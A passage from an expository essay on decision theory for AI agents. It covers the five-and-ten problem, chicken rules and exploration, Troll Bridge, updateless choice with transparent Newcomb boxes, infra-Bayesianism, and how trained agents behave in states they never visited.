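| Chicken rule for probabilities | it gives the action probability zero |
| Epsilon-chicken | it gives the action a probability below some small ε |
| Random exploration | a random draw, with probability ε, tells it to |

Under the chicken rule, an agent that proved it would not take the $10 would immediately take it. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so an agent with consistent logic never finds such a proof. A commenter on a related article calls this "blackmailing the world model". The rule also blocks the spurious proof, which works only if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10.

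Random exploration also provides evidence. An agent that takes the $10 bill one time in a hundred sees that doing so pays 10, and the trader who bet otherwise loses money each time. But the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the other rounds.

Giving every action some positive probability doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong, so it expects going right to end badly, and goes left. The agent can apply Bayes' rule, but this gives it the value of going right while damaged, when it wanted the value of deciding to go right. A robot that has already slipped has reason to suspect a worn motor, but a robot that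 is still choosing shouldn't evaluate one of its options as if it were a slip.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (EDT is evidential decision theory) follows Selten's construction more closely. A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether the probability of one event given another is above or below a chosen number, even if the events involve programs that consult the oracle. If the given event has probability zero, any answer counts as correct, so some oracles would lead the agent to take the $5.

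But that outcome is very unstable. As soon as the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10 bill, its conditional forecast for that bill is exactly right. The article therefore accepts only solutions that are limits of cases in which every possible set of oracle answers has positive probability. It proves that such a solution always exists and that the agent then takes the $10. It also notes the similarity to trembling-hand equilibrium.

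The author later found a flaw in decisions with more than one step. Suppose one part of an agent can stop and get 0, or pass control to a second part, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. There is a stable solution in which the first part passes and the second always chooses 1/2. The following trembles, which are only an illustration, show how this can happen:

| First part | Second part's choice | Probability | Payoff |
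|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 1/2 |
| Stops | 1 | ε | 0 |
| Passes | 1 | ε² | 1 |
| Stops | 1/2 | ε² | 0 |

If the second part conditions on choosing 1, it expects ε² / (ε + ε²), which goes to zero as ε shrinks. If it conditions on choosing 1/2, it expects almost 1/2. So it chooses 1/2 to avoid a threat that the first part never carries out. With Selten's independent trembles, the first part would almost always pass whatever the second chose, so choosing 1 would be worth almost 1. Critics of Selten's theory attack independence, but it is useful here because it prevents an agent from inferring a connection between the two parts' choices that doesn't exist.

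### Taking an action at random and choosing it

Even an accurate estimate from exploration can mislead an agent, because an action may have a different value when taken at random than when taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that sometimes explores at random and is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or dismisses it as a one-off. But if the agent learned from this that stealing was worthwhile and stole routinely, the interviewer would see that in its code and wouldn't hire it.

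*Two Major Obstacles* has a version with the two bills. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows as much as the agent, so neither can tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the extra reward is $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5, and that 1% of the time the agent takes the bill it doesn't prefer.

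| Bill the agent usually takes | Extra reward | Total with the $5 bill | Total with the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, the $10 bill is worth $5 more than the $5 bill, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with about $11 a round instead of about $104. Its estimates are correct for a single choice that the predictor didn't foresee. But they leave out what the agent would gain from a policy of taking the $5, which matters only because the predictor responds to that policy.

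Exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that if an agent had a button that would destroy the world, forced exploration would eventually make it press the button. With a one in 1,000 chance of pressing it at each decision, the agent has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 decisions. He would rather have agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. In a one-off decision, exploration makes the conditional probability defined but produces no information that the agent can use later.

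### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule is safer because it should never take effect in an agent that reasons soundly. But an agent with the rule has to consider what it would mean if the rule did take effect, and *Troll Bridge* shows that this reasoning can also go wrong. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing when the agent's logic is inconsistent, that is, when it can prove a contradiction.

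| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent stays where it is | 0 |
| The agent crosses and its logic is consistent | 10 |
| The agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of what each action would pay, and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It knows its own program and the troll's rule, and can reason as follows:

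1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and I cross anyway.
2. According to my program, I must also have found a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. My logic then gives two different payoffs for something I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, crossing really does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can now prove that crossing pays −10, without supposing anything about proofs.

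The agent can also prove that staying pays 0, so it stays.

Here the agent applies the model-fault explanation to itself, concluding that its reasoning would have to be unsound for it to cross. If it instead attributed the crossing to a tremble, such as stumbling onto the bridge, its logic could still be consistent and the bridge would hold.

Staying is a reasonable decision for this agent, because it acts only on proofs, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. In a second version, this certainty leads to a bad decision. The agent now uses probabilities and assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. If it assigns crossing probability zero, the chicken rule makes it cross. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the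 bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But almost the same proof still works. If the agent could prove that crossing is worth −10, it would never cross for its expected value, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is worth −10, so it doesn't cross.

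The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile as long as the bridge had more than about a one in 10 million chance of holding, but the agent would still refuse to cross.

Experience of crossing safely doesn't prevent this either. According to Demski, an agent that is based on a logical inductor and explores at random might cross successfully for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

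An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, so this can't happen to it. A troll could still punish it for exploring, and it might never learn to cross if it started out pessimistic. But an optimistic learner would cross every time and never have a reason to stop. Demski thinks Troll Bridge is more troubling because the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start.

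### Is the agent's inference sane?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One argued that the agent can cross only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Another argued that the agent is right about the kind of agent it is, because anyone who knew its program and saw it cross could infer that its logic was inconsistent.

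Demski's main objection is that the reasoning is circular, because the agent thinks crossing is foolish only because it has concluded that crossing would turn out badly. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, and that the move is therefore a mistake.

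When a commenter pressed him, Demski gave up part of this argument. He agreed that if a move looks foolish for independent reasons, it can be evidence that the player is having a bad day and will make more mistakes. He still rejected the inference when the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes that are supposed to follow it. He could imagine accepting the reasoning of the agent that acts only on proofs, but the agent that uses probabilities seemed to him "completely wrong", because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

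A third commenter suggested that the agent's inference is correct for an observer, but not for the agent while it is deciding. This seems right for the agent that reasons with probabilities. An observer has to explain a crossing that has happened, whereas the agent can still choose its reason for crossing, and a favourable bet would be a good reason.

Building an agent that respects this distinction is harder. The agent could take proofs less seriously, which might stop it from reaching the troublesome conclusion. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this unprincipled, since making an agent's reasoning stricter usually improves it and there is no independent reason to stop making it stricter at this point.

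He proposes giving the agent two estimates for each action, the usual conditional expectation and a separately calculated estimate of what would happen if the agent took the action. The agent acts on the second. He argues that the two must agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it was sure to lose. But they can differ inside a hypothetical argument.

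This is enough to block the proof. Suppose, as in step 1, that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Its separate estimate could still be 10, so it could cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge intact. Step 5 no longer follows, so the agent can't use Löb's theorem. Since it never proves that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation can also be 10, matching its separate estimate.

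Demski said he had not yet worked out how to calculate such an estimate. One of his ideas was to use bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action, and that don't automatically change when the agent proves something about what the action implies. This would mean giving up the usual ratio formula for conditional probability, even where it doesn't give 0/0. He thought this version would probably still need the chicken rule.

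### How learners value actions they don't take

Q-learning and SARSA avoid conditioning on the agent's own choice because they look up each action in their table of estimated values. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in problems where payoffs depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know it is always careful.

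Each problem specifies a payoff for every action under every policy, even if the policy never takes that action. There is therefore no 0/0 in the problem itself, but the learner still has to find out what those payoffs are. Bell and colleagues show that what it can learn depends on how much it explores, and use two definitions:

- A policy is strongly ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no alternative is better than any action it takes.
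- A policy is weakly ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, all the actions it takes are equally good. The actions it doesn't take can be better.

Suppose a learner's chance of choosing its highest-rated action approaches 1, and its estimates for all actions become accurate. Bell and colleagues prove that if its policy converges, it must converge to a strongly ratifiable one. For all the estimates to become accurate, the learner generally has to try every action infinitely often, though it can do so more and more rarely. If its estimates become accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, the policy it converges to is guaranteed only to be weakly ratifiable.

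In the five-and-ten problem, always taking the $5 is weakly ratifiable, because the agent takes only one action and has nothing to compare it with. It is not strongly ratifiable, because taking the $10 pays more. A learner can therefore get stuck at $5 only if it stops exploring.

Strong ratifiability doesn't guarantee a good result, however. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box or take both that box and an open one, and a predictor who knows its policy decides what to put in the closed box. In the version Bell and colleagues use, if the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

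- closed box only: 10*p*
- both boxes: 5 + 10*p*

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking only the closed box, whatever *p* is, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both, which pays 5. Always taking only the closed box pays 10, but a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on that policy, for the same reason that the agent with the extra reward moved to the $10 bill.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In another problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits for it there. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always gives most of the probability to the action it rates highest can't do this, so its policy keeps changing.

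*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) doesn't define payoffs for untaken actions. One of its examples shows why. An agent can take a certain 1/2 or choose a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its program would know its own choice and the value of each option. If it was going to choose the 1/2, it would know that the second option was worth 1 and choose that instead. If it was going to choose the second option, it would know that this option was worth 0 and choose the 1/2.

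Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

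This rules out taking the $5 forever in a repeated five-and-ten problem, as long as one of the hypotheses is "take the $10 and get 10". The agent would have to test this hypothesis, and each test would yield the predicted 10, so it could reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, it would have to estimate its reward at 10 or more, and it would have to take the $10 in almost every round to avoid overestimating. It never has to work out what an untaken bill would have paid. But it still has to try options it doubts, so an option that could do irreversible harm is as dangerous for it as for an agent that explores at random.

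### When the best response is well defined

Meulemans and colleagues return to conditioning on one's own actions, partly because language models also estimate conditional probabilities. Their agent considers many possible universes, each describing both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. To find its best response, it compares all possible policies, including those that take actions its self-model rules out.

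The best response is therefore well defined only if the agent's overall model gives positive probability to every finite history of actions and observations, and to every action that could follow it. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. They point out that it holds if one of the universes the agent considers possible is completely random.

This condition prevents 0/0, but the agent can still choose the $5 over the $10. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to a universe in which it always takes the $5 and gets 5, and 0.001 to a universe in which it picks a bill at random and gets 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability, whichever bill it picks. The first universe rules out taking the $10, so if the agent conditions on taking the $10, it becomes certain that it is in the random universe, where it expects 4. It expects almost exactly 5 from taking the $5, so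 it takes the $5. If the $10 bill pays 10, the agent never finds out, and its confidence in the first universe keeps growing.

The agent's forecast for the $10 bill comes entirely from a hypothesis added only to avoid dividing by zero. A designer could improve the forecast by adding a universe in which the agent sometimes takes the $10 and each bill pays its face value. If this universe had a probability of 0.01 and the agent took each bill half the time in it, the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 would be about 9.5.

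Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a related agent based on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. This agent predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Its conditional forecasts also require positive probabilities, which the distribution it uses provides.

The agent can still fail to learn an extremely simple environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for a sequence of actions chosen to mislead the agent, but they don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that if the agent's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment of this kind.

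## Does choosing a policy in advance settle what to do in an impossible situation?

An agent could avoid having to interpret an impossible observation by choosing a complete policy before it observes anything. It picks the policy with the highest expected payoff and follows it whatever happens. It never revises its beliefs after an observation, so it never has to divide by the impossible observation's probability, which is zero. Decision theorists call this approach updateless.

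In most problems, the approach gives the same advice as Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent makes one observation *o* and then acts. The expected payoff of a policy is the sum, over all possible observations, of

P(*o*) × (expected payoff after *o* from the action that the policy prescribes there).

If the policy has no effect on what the agent observes, the best policy takes the best action after each observation, which is what an agent using Bayes' rule would do once it had made the observation. An observation with probability zero adds nothing to a policy's expected utility, so a plan to drive down the stairs in the right-hand corridor would not lower the patrol robot's expected utility, just as the plan for a price war did not lower the monopolist's.

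The plan for an impossible situation starts to matter when somebody responds to the policy itself.

### Two transparent boxes

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the large box. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees what they contain, then takes either the large box or both. The small box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only the large one. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty.

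An agent that decides only after seeing two full boxes can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. But a perfect predictor would have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so an agent that would take both never sees two full boxes.

If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, any agent may find the large box full or empty. An agent that would leave the small box when both are full, but take it when the large box is empty, expects

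0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent that always takes both expects

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

| Plan if both are full | Plan if the large box is empty | Payoff, 1% error | Payoff, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | $11,000 | $1,000 |
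| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 | $0 |

For an error rate *e*, the first policy beats the third by $999,000 − $1,999,000 × *e*, so it is better whenever the predictor does even slightly better than a coin toss. Its advantage approaches $999,000 as *e* goes to zero, so the advice to leave the small box when both are full still holds in the limit.

Planning to take the small box when the large one is empty raises the agent's expected winnings by $1,000 × *e*, where *e* is the predictor's error rate, so the gain shrinks to zero as the predictor becomes perfect. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would leave the small box when both are full never sees an empty large box, and it has no reason in advance to plan on taking the $1,000. To recover the sensible plan, it has to assume a small chance of error and then let that chance go to zero, as Selten did. Choosing a policy in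 advance therefore settles what to do in an impossible situation only if the plan for that situation affects what happens elsewhere.

### Does the predictor's question have an answer?

The last column of the table assumes that a perfect predictor can ask what an agent would do on seeing two full boxes, even if the agent will never see them. Some critics of the approach doubt that this makes sense, arguing that a program that never runs never returns anything. Also, anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so if it is contradictory for the agent to see two full boxes, it is equally true that the agent would leave the small box and that it would take both.

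One proposal is to treat the observation as an input to the policy rather than as a fact about the world. If the agent is a program that turns camera images into actions, the predictor can consider what the program would return for an image of two full boxes. Any program does something when it receives an image, even if it only crashes. This approach also lets the agent respond differently to different impossible situations. If they were treated as contradictions, they would all be logically equivalent, and the agent would have one response to all of them. But an image of two full boxes is a different input from an image of a green sky.

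This seems a good answer to the question of what the predictor predicts. The predictor may not have to run the program, because it could prove that the program returns the same action for this image as for some other image. But the proposal doesn't show that an agent that actually receives the image should keep trusting the rest of its model.

Allowing a rare error also gives the question a meaning. Suppose the predictor draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it draws 1, fills the large box regardless of its prediction. Even if it draws 120, we can say what the agent would have done if the number had been 1. But this describes how the agent behaves towards an imperfect predictor, and an agent that knows the error rate may behave differently towards a perfect one.

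The agent might also wonder whether it is really standing in front of the boxes. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent on a simulated image of two full boxes, the copy does receive that image. An agent that sees two full boxes may therefore be the copy. If it is, leaving the small box gets the real agent at least $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If it isn't, leaving the small box costs $1,000. An agent that cares only about the real agent's money, and puts the probability of being the copy at *p*, should leave the small box if

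*p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

which means that *p* has to be above one in 1,000. The agent can reach the updateless answer this way while still learning from what it sees. The argument fails, though, if the predictor finds its answer by proof and never runs a copy.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent that chooses its policy in advance has to choose it under some model, and that model may be wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that the theory deals with reinforcement learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

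*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* uses a two-bit world to illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent gives positive probability only to 00, 01 and 10, but the truth is 11. When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the vaguer hypothesis that the first bit is 1, represented as the set of all probability distributions in which the first bit is 1. It scores each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

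To apply this to a predictor, the agent considers one environment for every policy the predictor might expect. It assigns an infinite payoff to acting against the prediction and, because it looks only at worst cases, ignores environments in which this might happen. In AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes. With two transparent boxes, however, the method works only if the predictor can make mistakes. The next table compares two policies that both take the small box when the large one is empty.

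| Predictor | Plan if both are full | Predictor expects the agent to leave the small box | Predictor expects it to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error | Leave the small box | $990,010 | infinite | $990,010 |
| 1% error | Take both | infinite | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| No error | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| No error | Take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

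The difference arises when an agent that would leave the small box faces a predictor that expects it to take both. If the predictor has any chance, however small, of filling the large box by mistake, the agent may get to act against the prediction, so the payoff is infinite and the agent can ignore this environment. If the predictor never makes this mistake, the large box is always empty, the agent takes its $1,000, and nothing shows that the prediction was wrong, so the two policies tie.

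*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls the condition that fails here pseudocausality. It requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. More precisely, if one policy can lead to a certain distribution of outcomes, and a second policy would act the same way in every situation with positive probability under that distribution, then the second policy could lead to the same distribution. A perfect predictor violates this. An agent that always takes both boxes is sure to find the large box empty and leave with $1,000. Another agent has the same policy except that it takes only the large box when it sees that both are full. It would also take both boxes if it found the large one empty, but it never finds it empty.

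The problem has two repairs, both of which resemble trembles. In the first, a coin occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor knows the result of the toss and fills the large box accordingly, so a wrong prediction about the agent's intentions might be exposed. The second, which needs no random actions, gives an infinitesimal probability instead of zero to the situation in which the agent could expose the error. It counts any such chance of an infinite payoff as infinitely valuable.

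A critic objected that the infinite payoff serves no real purpose, since the theorist adds certain cases by hand and the agent then ignores them. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do not use it. She said the important result is that, in repeated games of this kind, an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best possible payoff if pseudocausality holds, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner may not.

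### The green light

Kosoy was inclined to think agents shouldn't be expected to succeed when pseudocausality fails. A learner that observes something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to discard that hypothesis and rely on the others. An agent that sticks to its policy regardless isn't learning from the observation. The critic expected more of learning agents, and Kosoy answered that there was probably a theorem showing they can't do more.

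She then corrected herself about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory. An agent following that version would leave the small box in a repeated game with transparent boxes. But it could still choose differently from an updateless agent in the following game.

The agent sees a light that is always red, presses one of two buttons, and then plays Newcomb's problem with a closed large box. The predictor fills the large box if, for at least one of the buttons, the agent would take only that box if it saw a green light and pressed that button.

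An updateless agent plans to take only the large box if it sees green and both boxes if it sees red, and it would keep to this plan even if it did see green. Since it always sees red, it collects $1,001,000 with the amounts used above. Kosoy's other agent might take both boxes in either case, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that all its assumptions about the world needed revision. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty, so the agent would get $1,000.

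The updateless agent gets more money in the game as described, but a green light would show that the description is wrong. If the same person told the agent about the light and the predictor, the agent would then have reason to doubt both claims. Taking only the large box after seeing green would be a gamble, but it would cost at most $1,000.

Suppose the stakes are higher, and keeping to the plan after a green light would cost an amount *C*. If the designers allow a one in 1,000 chance of green, the plan is still worth having as long as

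0.001 × *C* < 0.999 × $1,000,000,

or *C* is below $999 million. This is the case for commitment, since even a very expensive plan can be worthwhile if the agent will rarely have to carry it out. But if the designers set the probability of green to zero, *C* drops out of the calculation, and the agent will commit itself to any loss at all. The physicalist agent's suspicion protects it from that mistake, at the price of $1,000,000 in every game where the light really is always red.

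### A working implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learner for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores a set of evaluators. Each one scores a policy by

λ × (expected payoff under a probability distribution) + *b*,

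where λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent doesn't discard their value, as Bayes' rule would. It adds to *b* the payoff that it expected from them, then rescales. If it had a 50% chance of a history worth 10, for example, *b* rises by 5 before rescaling. The agent therefore stays dynamically consistent, unlike Ortoleva's.

In the Newcomb test, the open box held $1 and the closed box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy. It also compares randomised policies directly, so it solved the problem with Death and the two cities, where the learners that Bell and colleagues studied can fail to converge.

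These results show that the method can run on a computer, but they don't test it on impossible observations. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. And because the large box was closed, the agent never saw anything that its own policy should have prevented.

In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's assumptions are wrong. The agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 more often than the other. In a risky world, that arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both the safe and the risky world without giving either a probability. The Bayesian agents it was compared with started with a fixed estimate of how common risky worlds are. The table includes the Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.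 The shortfall is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median shortfall | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Planning for the worst case prevented most of the damage from a badly wrong estimate, and did no worse than planning from a correct estimate when most worlds were risky. When most worlds were safe, it lost about 100 times as much as planning from the correct estimate. It also relied on the agent's designers to include worlds with the trap. If they had included only safe worlds, the agent's worst case would have been safe too.

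### A policy inherits the faults of its model

The same dependence on the agent's model is the main objection to choosing policies in advance. If the model is wrong, the best policy under it may be a bad one, and an agent that has resolved never to reconsider will keep following it.

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds with the transparent boxes, believing that the predictor errs 1% of the time, when in fact a coin toss decides whether to fill the large box. The agent always leaves the small box when both are full, so it expects to find the large box empty about 10 times. The large box is actually empty about 500 times, and the agent gives up $1,000 in each of the other 500 or so rounds. If its original model contained only the accurate predictor, the agent had no reason to choose a policy that would make use of this record.

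A better-prepared agent would have given some probability to the coin at the start. Its policy could then include taking both boxes once the large one has been empty about half the time. An updateless agent can learn this way, but only about possibilities it considered when it chose its policy. It also has to keep using its original probabilities.

The designers of the patrol robot could likewise include a motor slip and a map error in its model and work out the best policy for both. They would have to decide how probable each one is, just as they had to rank the two when using the rules of belief revision. Since nobody reads the robot's policy before it ends up in the right-hand corridor, its best plan for that corridor is the same one it would choose by applying Bayes' rule on arrival.

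## What do learned agents do in states their training or model left out?

The patrol robot's designers could plan for the right-hand corridor because they had thought of it. If they train the robot instead, its plan for that corridor comes from its training runs, but a robot that always turned left in training never went there.

Training scores a policy by the rewards it collects in the states it visits, so two policies that act alike in all of those states get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose the building has 25 junctions with three possible actions at each, and the training runs reach only 20 of them. For each way of handling those 20, there are 3⁵ = 243 complete policies that earn the same reward, including some that would lead the agent down the stairs. Nash equilibrium leaves a player's plans for unreached states open for the same reason.

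The robot's behaviour at the other five junctions depends on how the learner stores its policy. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) compares the two usual ways, tables and neural networks. A table has a separate entry for each situation, so the agent learns nothing about one situation from experience in another, and it behaves erratically in situations it has rarely met. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so it applies what it has learned to situations similar to those it knows. This often works, but the agent's behaviour in those new situations hasn't been tested against rewards. A network that learned to turn left at junctions may well turn left in the right-hand corridor too, whether or not the stairs are on that side.

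A trained policy also has no built-in way to detect that something has gone wrong, because it only maps states to actions. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* that when a faulty action takes an agent to an unexpected state, the policy treats that state as a normal result and continues from there.

### Exploration as trembling

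Exploration takes a learner to some of the states that its preferred policy avoids. An ε-greedy learner, for example, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, that such a learner is implicitly aiming at trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

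In the monograph's example, two agents always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays *c* | Partner plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays *b* | 1 | 1 |

Playing *a* against *c* is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can do better than 1. But if the partner plays *d* with probability ε = 0.01, *a* is worth 0.99 and *b* is worth 1.00, so the agent should switch to *b*. The partner has the same reason to prefer *c* to *d*. Of the three Nash equilibria without randomisation, only *b* with *c* remains optimal for both agents when each occasionally plays the wrong action by mistake (a "tremble"). Exploration pushes the learners towards this equilibrium.

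Garrido-Merchán also matches two common exploration methods to two equilibrium refinements. An ε-greedy learner makes minor and serious mistakes equally often, as Selten's definition allows. A Boltzmann learner chooses an action less often the worse it thinks the action is, as in Myerson's proper equilibrium. Both matches treat trembles as experiments, as Fudenberg and He do.

The monograph classes the link between trembling-hand perfection and robustness to noise as a structural analogy, its weakest grade of correspondence. One difference is that Selten's players know the perturbed game, while a learner has to discover it. The agent in the example can't tell *a* from *b* until it has played *a* in a round where its partner played *d*. With ε at 0.01, it has a 95% chance of seeing this within 300 rounds of playing *a*. Once ε shrinks to 0.0001, it needs about 30,000 such rounds for the same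 chance. If the designers reduce exploration too quickly, the agent can settle on *a*, even though *b* is the better reply at every positive value of ε.

Exploration also stays close to the usual path. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each state offers four actions, so that the agent takes any particular unplanned action one time in 400. If a state lies several such actions away, and each has to happen at a particular moment, visits to it soon become very rare:

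| Unplanned actions needed | Average number of runs per visit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 64 million |

Selten's players would choose well in all of these states. But a learner may practise often in the first kind, a little in the second and never in the third, so its behaviour in the third again depends on whatever its table or network happens to contain. After training, a broken motor or an unfamiliar partner can put the learner in the third kind of state within minutes.

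### Trembles on purpose

Learned agents have failed badly with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. d'Eon and colleagues note that policies trained by playing with copies of themselves can achieve near-perfect scores, yet fail to score a single point with policies from other training runs. One possible cause is that partners who learn together come to depend on private conventions. In one pair, a hint about a red card might mean "play your newest card", and in another it might mean "discard it". These conventions work during training because both partners follow them, but they fail when a new partner does not.

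d'Eon and colleagues wanted to avoid such brittle equilibria in simulated auctions of radio licences, where that much coordination between bidders would probably require illegal collusion. In the auctions they study, the price rises round by round until the bidders no longer want more licences than are on sale. While one bidder learns, its opponents choose an action at random 1% of the time. The trembles make it risky to rely on perfect coordination. They also help when two actions pay the same as long as everyone behaves as expected, because the payoffs may differ after an opponent does something odd. The final policies do not tremble.

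In one of the algorithms they used, only the opponents tremble, so the learning bidder does not guard against its own slips. That is closer to van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium than to Selten's definition. The trembles also stay at 1% throughout training instead of shrinking to zero, so the bidders learn to play a slightly different auction from the one in which the researchers evaluate them.

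One of their earlier experiments shows how an empty threat can appear in trained agents. The researchers had tried to limit the auction's length by penalising every bidder if the auction reached a maximum number of rounds. Weak bidders, who would otherwise have won nothing, threatened to keep bidding until the limit, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to prevent it. The weak bidders would not have wanted to carry out their threat, just as the monopolist would not have wanted to start a price war. The researchers now advise against such limits.

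Other researchers compute trembling-hand perfect equilibria directly, mostly for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a Nash strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, but it may fail to profit from the opponent's mistakes. Programs that beat top poker professionals were designed around Nash equilibrium. Suppose two perfect players would break even, and the opponent's blunder lets the program choose between winning 10 and winning nothing. A Nash equilibrium permits either choice, because the blunder never occurs when both players follow the equilibrium, but a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium requires the program to take the 10.

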